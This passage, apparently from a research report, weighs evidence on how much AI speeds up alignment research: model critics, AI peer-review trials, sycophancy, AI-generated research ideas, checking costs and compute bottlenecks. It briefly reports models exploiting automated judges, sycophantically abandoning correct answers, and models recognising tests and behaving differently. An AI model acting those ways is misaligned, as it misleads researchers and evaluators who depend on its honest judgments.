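Another, more demanding test used 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some, at first without seeing each other's ratings. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. They were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Depending on the rater, first ratings differed from the final group average by a mean of 0.081 to 0.127, and final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed by 0.169. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because each person's ratings are part of the average and GPT-5's are not.

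Most large disagreements between raters came from reading a text differently, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. Raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true could still agree on how strong the critique was. Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the position was that poverty doesn't make people less free, because nobody is actively interfering with them. The objection was that it would be odd to call someone unfree if their government had removed their legs at birth, but not if they had been born without legs. Four raters gave this critique overall ratings from 0.35 to 0.78, partly because they differed on how compelling they found the example.

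The ratings therefore reflect more than one person's taste, but the raters were a small group who worked on the project together, and Cooper and colleagues allow that other raters might have produced different results. A group with a different philosophical background might find different examples intuitive, or expect more detail before accepting that a critique has refuted something. Outside checks are also difficult. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tested its own models on up to 747 of the critiques, but the original prompt for all seven numbers wasn't public, so it had to write its own rating instructions and its scores aren't comparable with the published ones.

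### From rating an objection to finding one

The index measures how well models judge objections written by others. But before renting any chips, the insecure-code team wants to hear about any flaw its members have missed. A model could be good at recognising such a flaw when somebody else points it out and still never find it itself.

Cooper and colleagues can test this by having one model write a new critique of a position and a second model rate it. The second model first sees existing critiques of the same position with their expert ratings. They report that its ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add the test to the index, which doesn't yet include it. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, but this is little evidence about models in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for critiques that model judges disagreed about or wrongly rated highly.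 It is more worrying that models sometimes make a correct point, apparently by accident, and then show that they haven't understood it.

A model that rates objections well could make up for one that writes mediocre ones, because the team could ask for twenty objections, have them rated and read only the best. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up to LMCA, shows how this can go wrong. It tested Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, on critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Qwen gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the 58 written by models and 10% of the 42 written by humans. At the 29% rate, if fifteen of the team's twenty objections were worthless, about four of those would reach the shortlist. Even if all five sound ones got there too, nearly half the list would be worthless.

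The difference between 29% and 10% could mean that fluent, confident prose led Qwen to overrate critiques. It could also be a selection effect, since the researchers favoured model-written critiques that judges overrate. After further training on the expert's ratings, Qwen gave none of the worthless critiques 0.9 or more. In one run, twelve passes through 262 rated critiques cut its ranking error from 0.111 to 0.053. The shorter training used in the main experiments also improved its ratings of reworded critiques, so the improvement wasn't limited to the original wording.

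This weakens the majority's case somewhat. If models lag in conceptual work because reliable feedback is scarce, then a few hundred careful ratings may help a lot, at least with judging arguments. Training models to write better arguments would be riskier. A model rewarded for scoring well with an automated judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* predicts that this will be a major challenge.

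Reading criticism also takes time. Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short position and critique, so twenty objections would take the insecure-code team between 1 hour 40 minutes and 5 hours. That is worthwhile if one objection saves three weeks on a useless experiment, even if the other nineteen are worthless. The value of a model critic depends much more on whether it ever finds the important objection than on the average quality of its objections, so an average score like LMCA's is a poor measure of it.

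### Feedback on papers and reviews

Peer review gives some evidence from real use. The largest controlled trial took place at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that comments on reviewers' reports. It flagged vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the comments, and the paper's authors never saw them.

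They randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which the system would comment on none, half or all of the reviews. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. In the feedback group, 18,946 reviews received comments, 2,692 were good enough to need none, and 829 received none because the comments failed automatic quality tests.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first figure leaves out reviews that the system rated as already good. Even if reviewers revised none of those, the rate for the whole feedback group would be 22.4%, so the comments clearly had an effect.

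It is less clear how much the reviews improved. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these 100 from cases where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Across all the reviews, reviewers adopted fewer than one suggestion in five. Authors' replies were 6% longer when their reviewer was in the feedback group. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review in that group and 30.8% for the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

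One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system's feedback was that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 with a particular dataset. This help was useful, but the criticism came from the reviewer. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to sharpen existing points, not to suggest new ones, so the trial can't show that models find flaws that people miss. The trial also used the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now far behind the best models.

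In a second experiment, researchers randomly assigned authors of preprints (papers posted online before peer review) to receive either an email with a link to AI feedback or no email. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes the experiment, which covered 34,340 preprints. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of AI in peer review, reports that among 31,020 manuscripts, the feedback raised the share revised within a month by 12.55% relative to the control group, and by more for authors with less access to established feedback networks. A 12.55% relative increase would raise a 10% revision rate to about 11.3%. The control group got no email, so some authors may have revised simply because a message reminded them of their paper.

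Conference pilots come closer to showing that models find real errors, although they had no control groups. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) summarises trials of Google's Paper Assistant Tool at two 2026 conferences, STOC for theoretical computer science and ICML for machine learning. Of the participants, 92.1% found the feedback helpful, and 35.4% of those with theory papers said it had revealed gaps that took over an hour to fix. Finding such gaps would be a substantial gain, but an author can confirm a gap in a proof by working through the step in question, which isn't possible when a model objects that a definition of misalignment leaves out something important.

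At AAAI-26, another AI conference, all 22,977 papers in full review received an AI review as well as human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that in 5,834 survey responses, participants preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy and suggestions for research. The survey was optional, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The results still suggest that model criticism can compete with what conference reviewers have time to write. A colleague who knows the subject well and spends an afternoon on the draft is much harder to match.

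### When the critic agrees with the author

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, is a particular problem for criticism because a critic is most useful when the author is wrong and doesn't know it. In 2024, Abram Demski complained that models agreed with whatever he said.

Cooper and colleagues considered whether newer models would judge arguments worse if their developers had trained them harder to please users, and found that newer models generally judged better. This provides only limited reassurance, because a model rating one stranger's critique of another's position, as in LMCA, has no user to please. The insecure-code team would be asking a model about the team's own plan, and might well argue back.

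Researchers usually test this by disputing a model's answer to a question with a known solution. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, in which the model gives up a right answer, from progressive sycophancy, in which it switches from a wrong answer to the right one. In both cases the challenge includes fabricated support, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. A model that switches to the right answer because of an invented paper is right by luck, so the change isn't evidence of good reasoning.

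*Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that when a limit on reply length stops a model from finishing its reasoning, caving in and self-correction look like one general tendency to change its answer, and measures that suppress one also suppress the other. When the model can reason in full, the two can be distinguished, and self-correction is the larger effect. This is more encouraging than older worries about sycophancy would suggest, and it is a reason to let a model critic write at length.

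Still, arguing with a model can do harm even if it corrects mistakes more readily than it caves in. Suppose that it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and that under pressure it abandons 10% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. It loses eight right answers and gains six, so it ends up worse. If it had started with 60 right answers, it would have lost six and gained twelve. In general, pushing back helps only if

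(1 − *a*) × *r* > *a* × *c*,

where *a* is the share of answers that are right at the start, *r* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and *c* the share of right answers that it abandons. With the same *r* and *c*, the better the critic, the more there is to lose by arguing with it.

None of these quantities can be measured in a conceptual dispute, because there is no answer key. Suppose the model objects that both explanations of the insecure-code result predict the same outcome. The team replies that its control data rule this out, and the model agrees. That agreement doesn't show whether the team corrected a mistaken objection or talked the model out of a sound one. To find out, somebody has to write down what each explanation predicts with the control data included, which is the work the team had hoped to hand over to the model.

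## Proposing ideas and drafting arguments

In the examples so far, people wrote the arguments and plans, and models found sources or gave criticism. The minority's third premise is that models also bring large gains in drafting. The best evidence comes from two linked studies of research ideas in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI research that deals with text. In the first, experts rated untested proposals by researchers and by a model. In the second, researchers carried out some of those proposals, and experts rated the results.

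### Ratings before any experiment

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 NLP researchers to write one idea each and 79 to review ideas. Some did both, so there were 104 participants in total. Each writer picked one of seven topics, such as bias, factuality or safety, and proposed a new way of prompting language models. Writers spent an average of 5.5 hours on the task and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas.

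The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the competing ideas. For each topic, it searched for related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. Only about 200 remained after a program removed near-duplicates. The model compared these in pairs, and the researchers used the ones it ranked highest. They also tested another set of machine ideas that Si had chosen by hand.

Reviewers didn't know where an idea came from. They spent about 32 minutes on each idea and scored it from 1 to 10. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' 4.84. This difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The model's ideas also scored higher for excitement, but this difference was not significant when each idea was one data point. Feasibility, expected effectiveness and the overall score showed no significant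 difference in any of these three tests.

The reviewers often disagreed. When the researchers split them into two groups and compared which ideas each ranked near the top or bottom, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement and novelty, but hardly at all with their scores for feasibility.

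### Ratings after execution

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from the first study. The model had written 24 of these ideas and people had written 19. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper that four or five experts reviewed blind.

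| Average rating (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The ideation–execution gap is the drop in an idea's ratings after someone carries it out. For effectiveness, the gap was 1.88 points for the model's ideas and 0.05 for the human ideas. With each idea as one data point, the model's ideas scored significantly higher on all four ratings before execution, and their scores also dropped significantly more on all four. After execution, the human ideas scored higher on every rating, but none of these differences was significant.

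If each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, the human lead becomes significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, though not for novelty. But several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about how good a model's ideas are in general, so this analysis overstates how certain the result is. The studies show that the model's lead disappeared, but they don't establish that the human ideas were better.

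Part of the explanation is that the first reviewers had to guess how the experiments would turn out. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. The later reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high running costs. One of the model's proposals had impressed the first reviewers with its plan to have native speakers and cultural experts rate the outputs. The researcher who carried it out used a model as the rater instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Six of the model's ideas and none of the human ones lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

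Part of the drop may be due to chance. The 24 AI ideas that researchers carried out had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with 5.48 for all 49 in the main AI set. For the human ideas, the figures were 4.83 and 5.10. An unusually high rating is often partly luck, so a later rating of the same idea tends to be lower. Measured from the full-set averages, effectiveness falls by about 1.4 points for the AI ideas and 0.3 for the human ones. The difference between the two drops is then about 1.0 points, compared with 1.8 in the published figures. That is still substantial, but this correction is rough and has not been tested for statistical significance.

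Selection may also have contributed. The model's ideas were the most promising-looking of about 200 on each topic, while each person submitted only one. Picking the best-looking ideas from a large pool favours those that look better than they are. The insecure-code team would run the same risk if it asked a model for 200 explanations of the misalignment and pursued the one that looked best.

The main lesson for the minority's premise is that ratings given before any experiment overstated the model's contribution. Someone who read only the 2024 study could reasonably have concluded that models were already better than experts at proposing research. The early ratings were also poor predictors of how individual ideas would turn out. The correlation between effectiveness ratings before and after execution was 0.17 for the model's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. The human ideas kept their average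 rating after execution, but reviewers couldn't tell in advance which of them would work.

### Do the results still apply?

The most obvious objection is that the model was old. No study with newer models seems to have repeated the comparison by rating both human and machine ideas before and after execution. The nearest follow-up is *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 proposed changes to training code. An automated system ran the experiments, and the models used the results to propose more changes.

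One task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems within a time limit. The best machine solution reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the starting code and 68.8% for the best student on a Stanford course. The other task was to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The best machine solution took 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 minutes for the starting code and 2.1 minutes for the human record.

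Newer models can find ideas that work, at least when they can try hundreds and keep the best. But this supports the majority view more than the minority view, because much of the selection came from running experiments. In a test with GPT-5, searching with feedback from results clearly worked better than generating the same number of ideas without it.

Other evidence on newer models covers only their proposals. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons from 105 computer scientists. GPT-5.1 ranked first, and two Claude 4.5 models were also in the top four. The study compared the systems only with each other, so the ranking doesn't show how they compare with people. It also doesn't show whether their ideas would work when carried out.

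Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentIdeaBench*, found that models with more recent training data wrote better hypotheses. On a ten-point scale, scores rose by 1.16 points a year when models searched the literature themselves and by 0.54 when they worked from a fixed reading list. Searching made the hypotheses clearer, more specific and more feasible, but no more original. Award-winning human papers, rewritten as short hypotheses, averaged 7.71, higher than any model. However, award winners are a demanding comparison, and the raters were also models.

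The most favourable result for newer models comes from *Sci-Reasoning* (2026), which tested whether they could predict successful research. For each of 77 papers selected for talks at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, models received the earlier work it built on and proposed ten ideas. For 42.9% of the papers, at least one of Claude Opus 4's ideas matched what the researchers had done. The researchers had already carried out their ideas successfully, so the test avoids the main weakness of the 2024 study. But knowing which earlier papers to combine is a large hint, and another model judged the matches. A researcher with the same ten ideas would also have to choose which one to pursue.

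Another objection is that the writers may not have submitted their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. This could explain some of the model's early lead in novelty, but not why scores for the model's ideas fell further after execution, since the human ideas were the same before and after.

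It is harder to say whether the results apply to conceptual work, because all the ideas concerned prompting methods that an experiment could test. Reviewers can't mark down a philosophical argument for a poor benchmark score, so its ratings might fall less on closer examination. But an argument may never get a test as revealing as 103 hours of implementation, so if its first readers overrate it, the mistake could last much longer.

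### Writing up a thought and producing one

"Drafting an argument" with a language model can mean having it write up a researcher's idea or having it come up with the idea. Suppose a member of the insecure-code team has realised that if fine-tuning changed the model's general character, the fine-tuned model should also behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. She might ask a language model to turn her rough notes on this into a page of prose. If she had instead asked it why the misalignment happens, and it had suggested both the explanation and the prediction, the idea would have come from the language model. Many researchers now draft prose with AI, but we can't tell from that alone which kind of help they are getting.

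The first of the two Stanford studies gives some evidence that even a 2024 model could write up existing research ideas fluently without losing their content. To hide differences in style, Si and colleagues had a model rewrite every proposal in the same format. Si then checked that each human proposal had kept its content. In a small test, experts could tell human from AI ideas only half the time, no better than guessing. The study didn't compare how long researchers took with and without the tool, so it can't show whether the model saved time. A 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang found that generative AI improved both productivity and quality in knowledge work, but it didn't study alignment research.

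People often use a model to propose ideas and draft arguments at the same time. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 one-page proposals by student teams, some working with AI and some without. Human reviewers found no significant difference in quality, but GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, gave higher scores to the proposals written with AI. Students who used AI found it more helpful than they had expected but reported a smaller speedup than they had predicted. The study was small, and teams with and without AI worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so differences between the questions could have hidden a real effect.

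Language models tend to produce a narrow range of research ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared ideas from published papers with ones that models generated from the same background literature. The models' ideas clustered around combining and synthesising existing work, while the human ideas covered a much wider range of problems and methods. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that AI ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords that marked the research frontier a year later, compared with 36.5% for human papers that built on the same earlier work. Lower coverage doesn't necessarily mean worse ideas, since an unfashionable idea may be the better one. Still, the two results make it less likely that a model would supply the unusual distinction that a stuck conceptual debate needs.

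Ideas also keep developing after a project's experiments begin. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) traced how the central idea changed in eight AI projects, and each time the decisive change came from a particular result or paper. If that is typical, slow experiments will also slow down the production of ideas, however quickly a model can draft. Some exceptions fit the minority's view better. In the work behind direct preference optimization, a method of training models on people's preferences, a mathematical derivation played the role an experiment usually plays.

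A reader who sees only the text may miss what an idea has gained from this process. In a blind test, Li and Chen gave a model judge two improved versions of each of 26 early ideas. One described what the researchers went on to do, with the results removed, and the other was a model's untested rewrite. The judge preferred the researchers' version 13 times and the rewrite 10 times, and was inconsistent in the other three cases. The rewrites were longer, which may have helped them, and 26 pairs are too few for a precise estimate. But the judge clearly had trouble telling ideas developed through a project from untested rewrites.

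### The cost of checking

A model can draft an argument in seconds, so a researcher who uses one spends most of the time checking whether the drafts are any good. If a share *p* of drafts is usable, the researcher has to check 1/*p* of them on average to find a usable one. If each check takes *c* minutes, that takes *c*/*p* minutes on average.

All the figures in the next example are invented. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and writing an argument unaided takes 90.

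- If one draft in five is usable (*p* = 0.2), a usable argument costs 10/0.2 = 50 minutes, so the model makes the job 1.8 times faster.
- If one in ten is usable (*p* = 0.1), it costs 10/0.1 = 100 minutes, which is slower than writing it unaided.

The two methods take the same time on average at *p* = 10/90, or about one usable draft in nine. Models help much more with writing up an existing thought, because the researcher knows what the page should contain. She might need only five minutes to check each draft and find nine in ten usable, so a usable page would take less than six minutes of checking on average.

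This calculation assumes checks never fail. Suppose instead that a check lets through 5% of bad drafts, and that each one let through wastes five hours before someone finds the mistake. At *p* = 0.2, the researcher checks four bad drafts for every usable one and accepts an average of 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 of them, which adds 60 minutes per usable draft. At *p* = 0.1, there are nine bad drafts for every usable one, and the added time is 135 minutes.

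People also write bad arguments. If one unaided argument in ten is bad and causes the same 300-minute loss, each usable argument takes an average of (90 + 0.1 × 300)/0.9, or about 133 minutes.

| Minutes per usable argument (invented figures) | Model, *p* = 0.2 | Model, *p* = 0.1 | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| If no bad argument gets through | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| If some do, and each wastes five hours | 110 | 235 | 133 |

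At *p* = 0.2, working with the model is still faster overall, but only if a bad argument wastes less than about nine hours, because the researcher accepts 0.2 bad arguments for each usable one with the model and 0.11 without it. A bad argument that sent the insecure-code team into a useless three-week experiment would waste far more time than that.

Asking for more drafts doesn't necessarily help either, because they start to repeat each other. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas mentioned earlier were distinct. Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, therefore measures the cost per idea that is both strong and different from the others, a ratio like *c*/*p*. In Zhang's test, raw ideas produced no successes, but when the model first developed a varied selection of them, there were about 24 per run. This suggests that *p* can rise before a person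 reads anything. The evidence is weak, however, because one very small model both wrote and scored the ideas.

In the Stanford studies, reviewing an idea took 32 minutes and writing one took 5.5 hours. With those times in the formula, a model would save time if slightly more than one idea in ten were usable. But the reviews barely predicted which ideas would work, and carrying out an idea to find out took another 103 hours on average. The model's ideas took about 94 hours and the human ones about 113, a difference that Si and colleagues consider unsurprising in such a small sample. If both kinds take 103 hours, using a model's idea would save only 5.5 hours out of 108.5, or about 5%, even if it took no time to write or review. To break even, the model's ideas would have to work about 95% as often as the researcher's own. If 20% of the researcher's ideas work, for example, at least 19% of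 the model's would have to. A study of 43 projects is much too small to detect a difference that small.

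## Compute as a limit on experiments

The minority's fourth premise is that limited compute keeps experiments slow. How much this matters depends on how much of a project consists of experiments and whether more thinking can make up for less compute. In the Stanford studies, nearly all the time went into carrying out ideas rather than writing them.

### A ten-week project

Suppose that a project takes two weeks of reading and thinking and eight weeks of experiments. If a model makes the reading and thinking three times faster, the project takes 8.67 weeks, so it is only 1.15 times faster overall. If the experiments take half as long instead, the project takes six weeks and is 1.67 times faster. In general, if a stage takes up a share *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

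1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. The table applies this formula to three invented projects, each of which takes ten weeks without AI.

| Speed-up of the whole project | 2 weeks' thinking, 8 weeks' experiments | 5 weeks of each | 10 weeks' thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking three times faster | 1.15 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Thinking takes no time | 1.25 | 2 | no limit |
| Experiments twice as fast | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1 |

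The purely conceptual project speeds up by the full factor of three. Without AI, it takes as long as the project with eight weeks of experiments. With AI, a group could finish 2.6 conceptual projects in the time the experimental one takes. If experiments are the limiting stage, mixed projects gain little from faster reading, so conceptual projects take less time relative to empirical ones. Researchers then have a reason to do more conceptual projects, provided the results are still worth as much.

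Even 1.15 may be too high for a group that overlaps its projects. If the group spends most of the eight weeks waiting for chips, it can read for the next project during that time. It then finishes a project every eight weeks no matter how fast it reads.

All of this assumes the eight weeks are fixed, but a group with more time to think might design smaller experiments or notice that it doesn't need one of them.

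### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. The most common one in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

*K* is research compute, *L* is research labour, γ is the weight on compute (between 0 and 1), and *F* is the resulting research effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Researchers can make up for missing chips when σ is high, but when it is near zero, every experiment needs a fixed amount of compute and labour, and extra researchers have to wait for chips. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ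 × *L*^(1 − γ).

Suppose that compute (*K*) and labour (*L*) both start at 1 and γ is 0.5, so research effort is also 1. Labour then increases tenfold while compute stays the same.

- If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3.
- If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and effort rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with ten times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
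|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| near 0 | 1 | 1 |

Economists call two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If two inputs are complements, holding one fixed always limits output, but the limit can be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that with ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83), an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times faster. Someone could therefore accept that compute is a bottleneck and still expect a very large speed-up. For a tenfold increase in labour, the difference between a σ of 0.83 and a σ of 1 has little effect on the speed-up.

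The formula is less trustworthy for extreme changes. It treats both inputs alike, so with σ = 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited chips would at most double what today's researchers achieve, which is hard to believe.

### Opposite estimates from the same firms

Davidson quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to provide one. They asked whether AI that does AI research could set off explosive progress without more chips, which they consider plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below 1.

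They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one firm in one year. For each observation, they estimated headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the amount of compute used for research. They then looked at how the firms' compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff.

The baseline version uses raw compute as the input. Its estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The alternative version uses the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models, and its estimate is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that extra labour is almost useless without more experiments.

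The same history can suggest that compute and researchers are substitutes or that they are complements. Suppose that the price of a chip-hour falls from $4 to $1 while wages stay the same, that a near-frontier experiment grows from 1,000 chip-hours to 10,000, and that compute rises from half of a firm's research spending to 70%. Measured in chip-hours, compute gets cheaper and the firm shifts its spending towards it, as one would expect with substitutes. But the price of an experiment rises from $4,000 to $10,000. Measured in experiments, the firm behaves as one would expect with complements, spending a larger share of its money on something that has become more expensive, presumably because its researchers can't do without it.

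So the disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu don't settle this. The raw-compute version has somewhat better data, but adding the size of the largest models to the calculation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct.

The data are also weak. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. A different but constant ratio would not change the estimates of σ, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because the ratio determines how many experiments a firm can run.

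Whitfill and Wu report that their results were qualitatively similar in every robustness test. That description fits the near-frontier version, whose estimates all stayed around zero or below, but it fits the raw-compute version less well. The raw-compute estimate fell to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with only the data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different method of pricing compute. An elasticity below 1 indicates complements, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to be sure.

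### Later work on the bottleneck

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a broader analysis by nine economists including Whitfill and Wu, describes the 2025 findings as inconclusive. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham list experiments among several possible bottlenecks on AI progress, but don't consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

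Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to raise research productivity for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their rough calibration is 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have reported becoming about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the required 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also point out that speeding up people's tasks tends to raise research output by a smaller amount, because labour is only one of the inputs.

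The return could be below the threshold because researchers are waiting for chips, or because the models aren't yet useful enough. We can't determine from the 9% figure how much of the shortfall is due to limited compute.

AI labour also needs chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A chip that runs an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. The example above, which multiplies labour by ten and leaves compute for experiments unchanged, is therefore optimistic if the labour comes from AI and the total number of chips is fixed.

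*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the compute that runs AI researchers. It uses an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. Uncertainty about the elasticity explains only about 2% of the variation in whether acceleration occurs. The model deliberately leaves out compute for experiments, so these results are not evidence that experiments are a minor constraint.

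Two other arguments bear on whether experiments have to grow. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports in a guest post for Epoch AI that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and validate. This favours the near-frontier version. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) respond to the bottleneck argument by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. That helps a lab that keeps testing models of a given ability, but if a lab uses the savings to train larger models, its experiments may grow just as fast.

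A randomised trial could settle more than any of these arguments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposed randomising compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of both labour and compute, perhaps with AI providing the labour to save money. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

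### From frontier laboratories to alignment

These estimates come from firms that were trying to build more capable models, so they may not apply to alignment. An engineer with a new training method has to know whether it will still work in the next very large model. The insecure-code team wants to know why fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, and can learn a good deal from small open models. Its experiments don't have to grow whenever companies train larger models, so the raw-compute version probably describes its work better.

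Small experiments are also easy to run in parallel. In the table for the insecure-code project, the running stage took three weeks. If that stage consists of 21 one-day fine-tuning runs on a single rented chip, the team could rent 21 chips for one day at about the same cost. This would cut the running stage to a day and the whole project from twelve weeks to a little over nine, without any help from AI. Chip time limits the pace of such a project only if the team can't get that many chips at once, or if it needs the result of one run to design the next.

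Other alignment questions are much closer to the near-frontier case. A small model may be unable to recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, so a team studying that ability may have to use a recent large model. The team can often pay the developer to query one, which costs far less than training a model, but the developer usually won't let outsiders inspect or change the model's internal parameters. Outsiders therefore can't run some experiments, however much chip time they can afford. A fix that works in a small model also needs to be tested in a large one before anybody should rely on it, and that test may depend on whether a company is willing to run it.

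The premise that compute limits experiments is therefore weakest for alignment questions that small models can help answer, and strongest for work on abilities that only the largest models have. Work on those abilities should become more important as more of the worrying behaviour appears only in the most capable models.

### Who has enough compute

There is little evidence on how much compute is available to alignment researchers outside the large companies. The best survey covers AI researchers in general. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of this 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States, about two thirds of them academics.

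Most respondents didn't see compute as their main problem. For their most significant recent project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would buy compute. Over the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute.

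But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute. Academics were also more likely than industry researchers to say their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, although the two groups reported using similar numbers of chip-hours on their most compute-intensive projects. Gelles and colleagues note that the academics may have been using cheaper and slower chips.

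The survey is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. People tend to choose projects they have the resources for, so a researcher who has never considered working on large models won't report rejecting such a project. More importantly, the survey took place before AI could do much of the work. If skilled people were the scarcest input in 2022 and AI now supplies some of their skills, compute may run short next. For example, a group that could run ten experiments a month but analyse only five had compute to spare, but it will run short if AI lets it analyse thirty.

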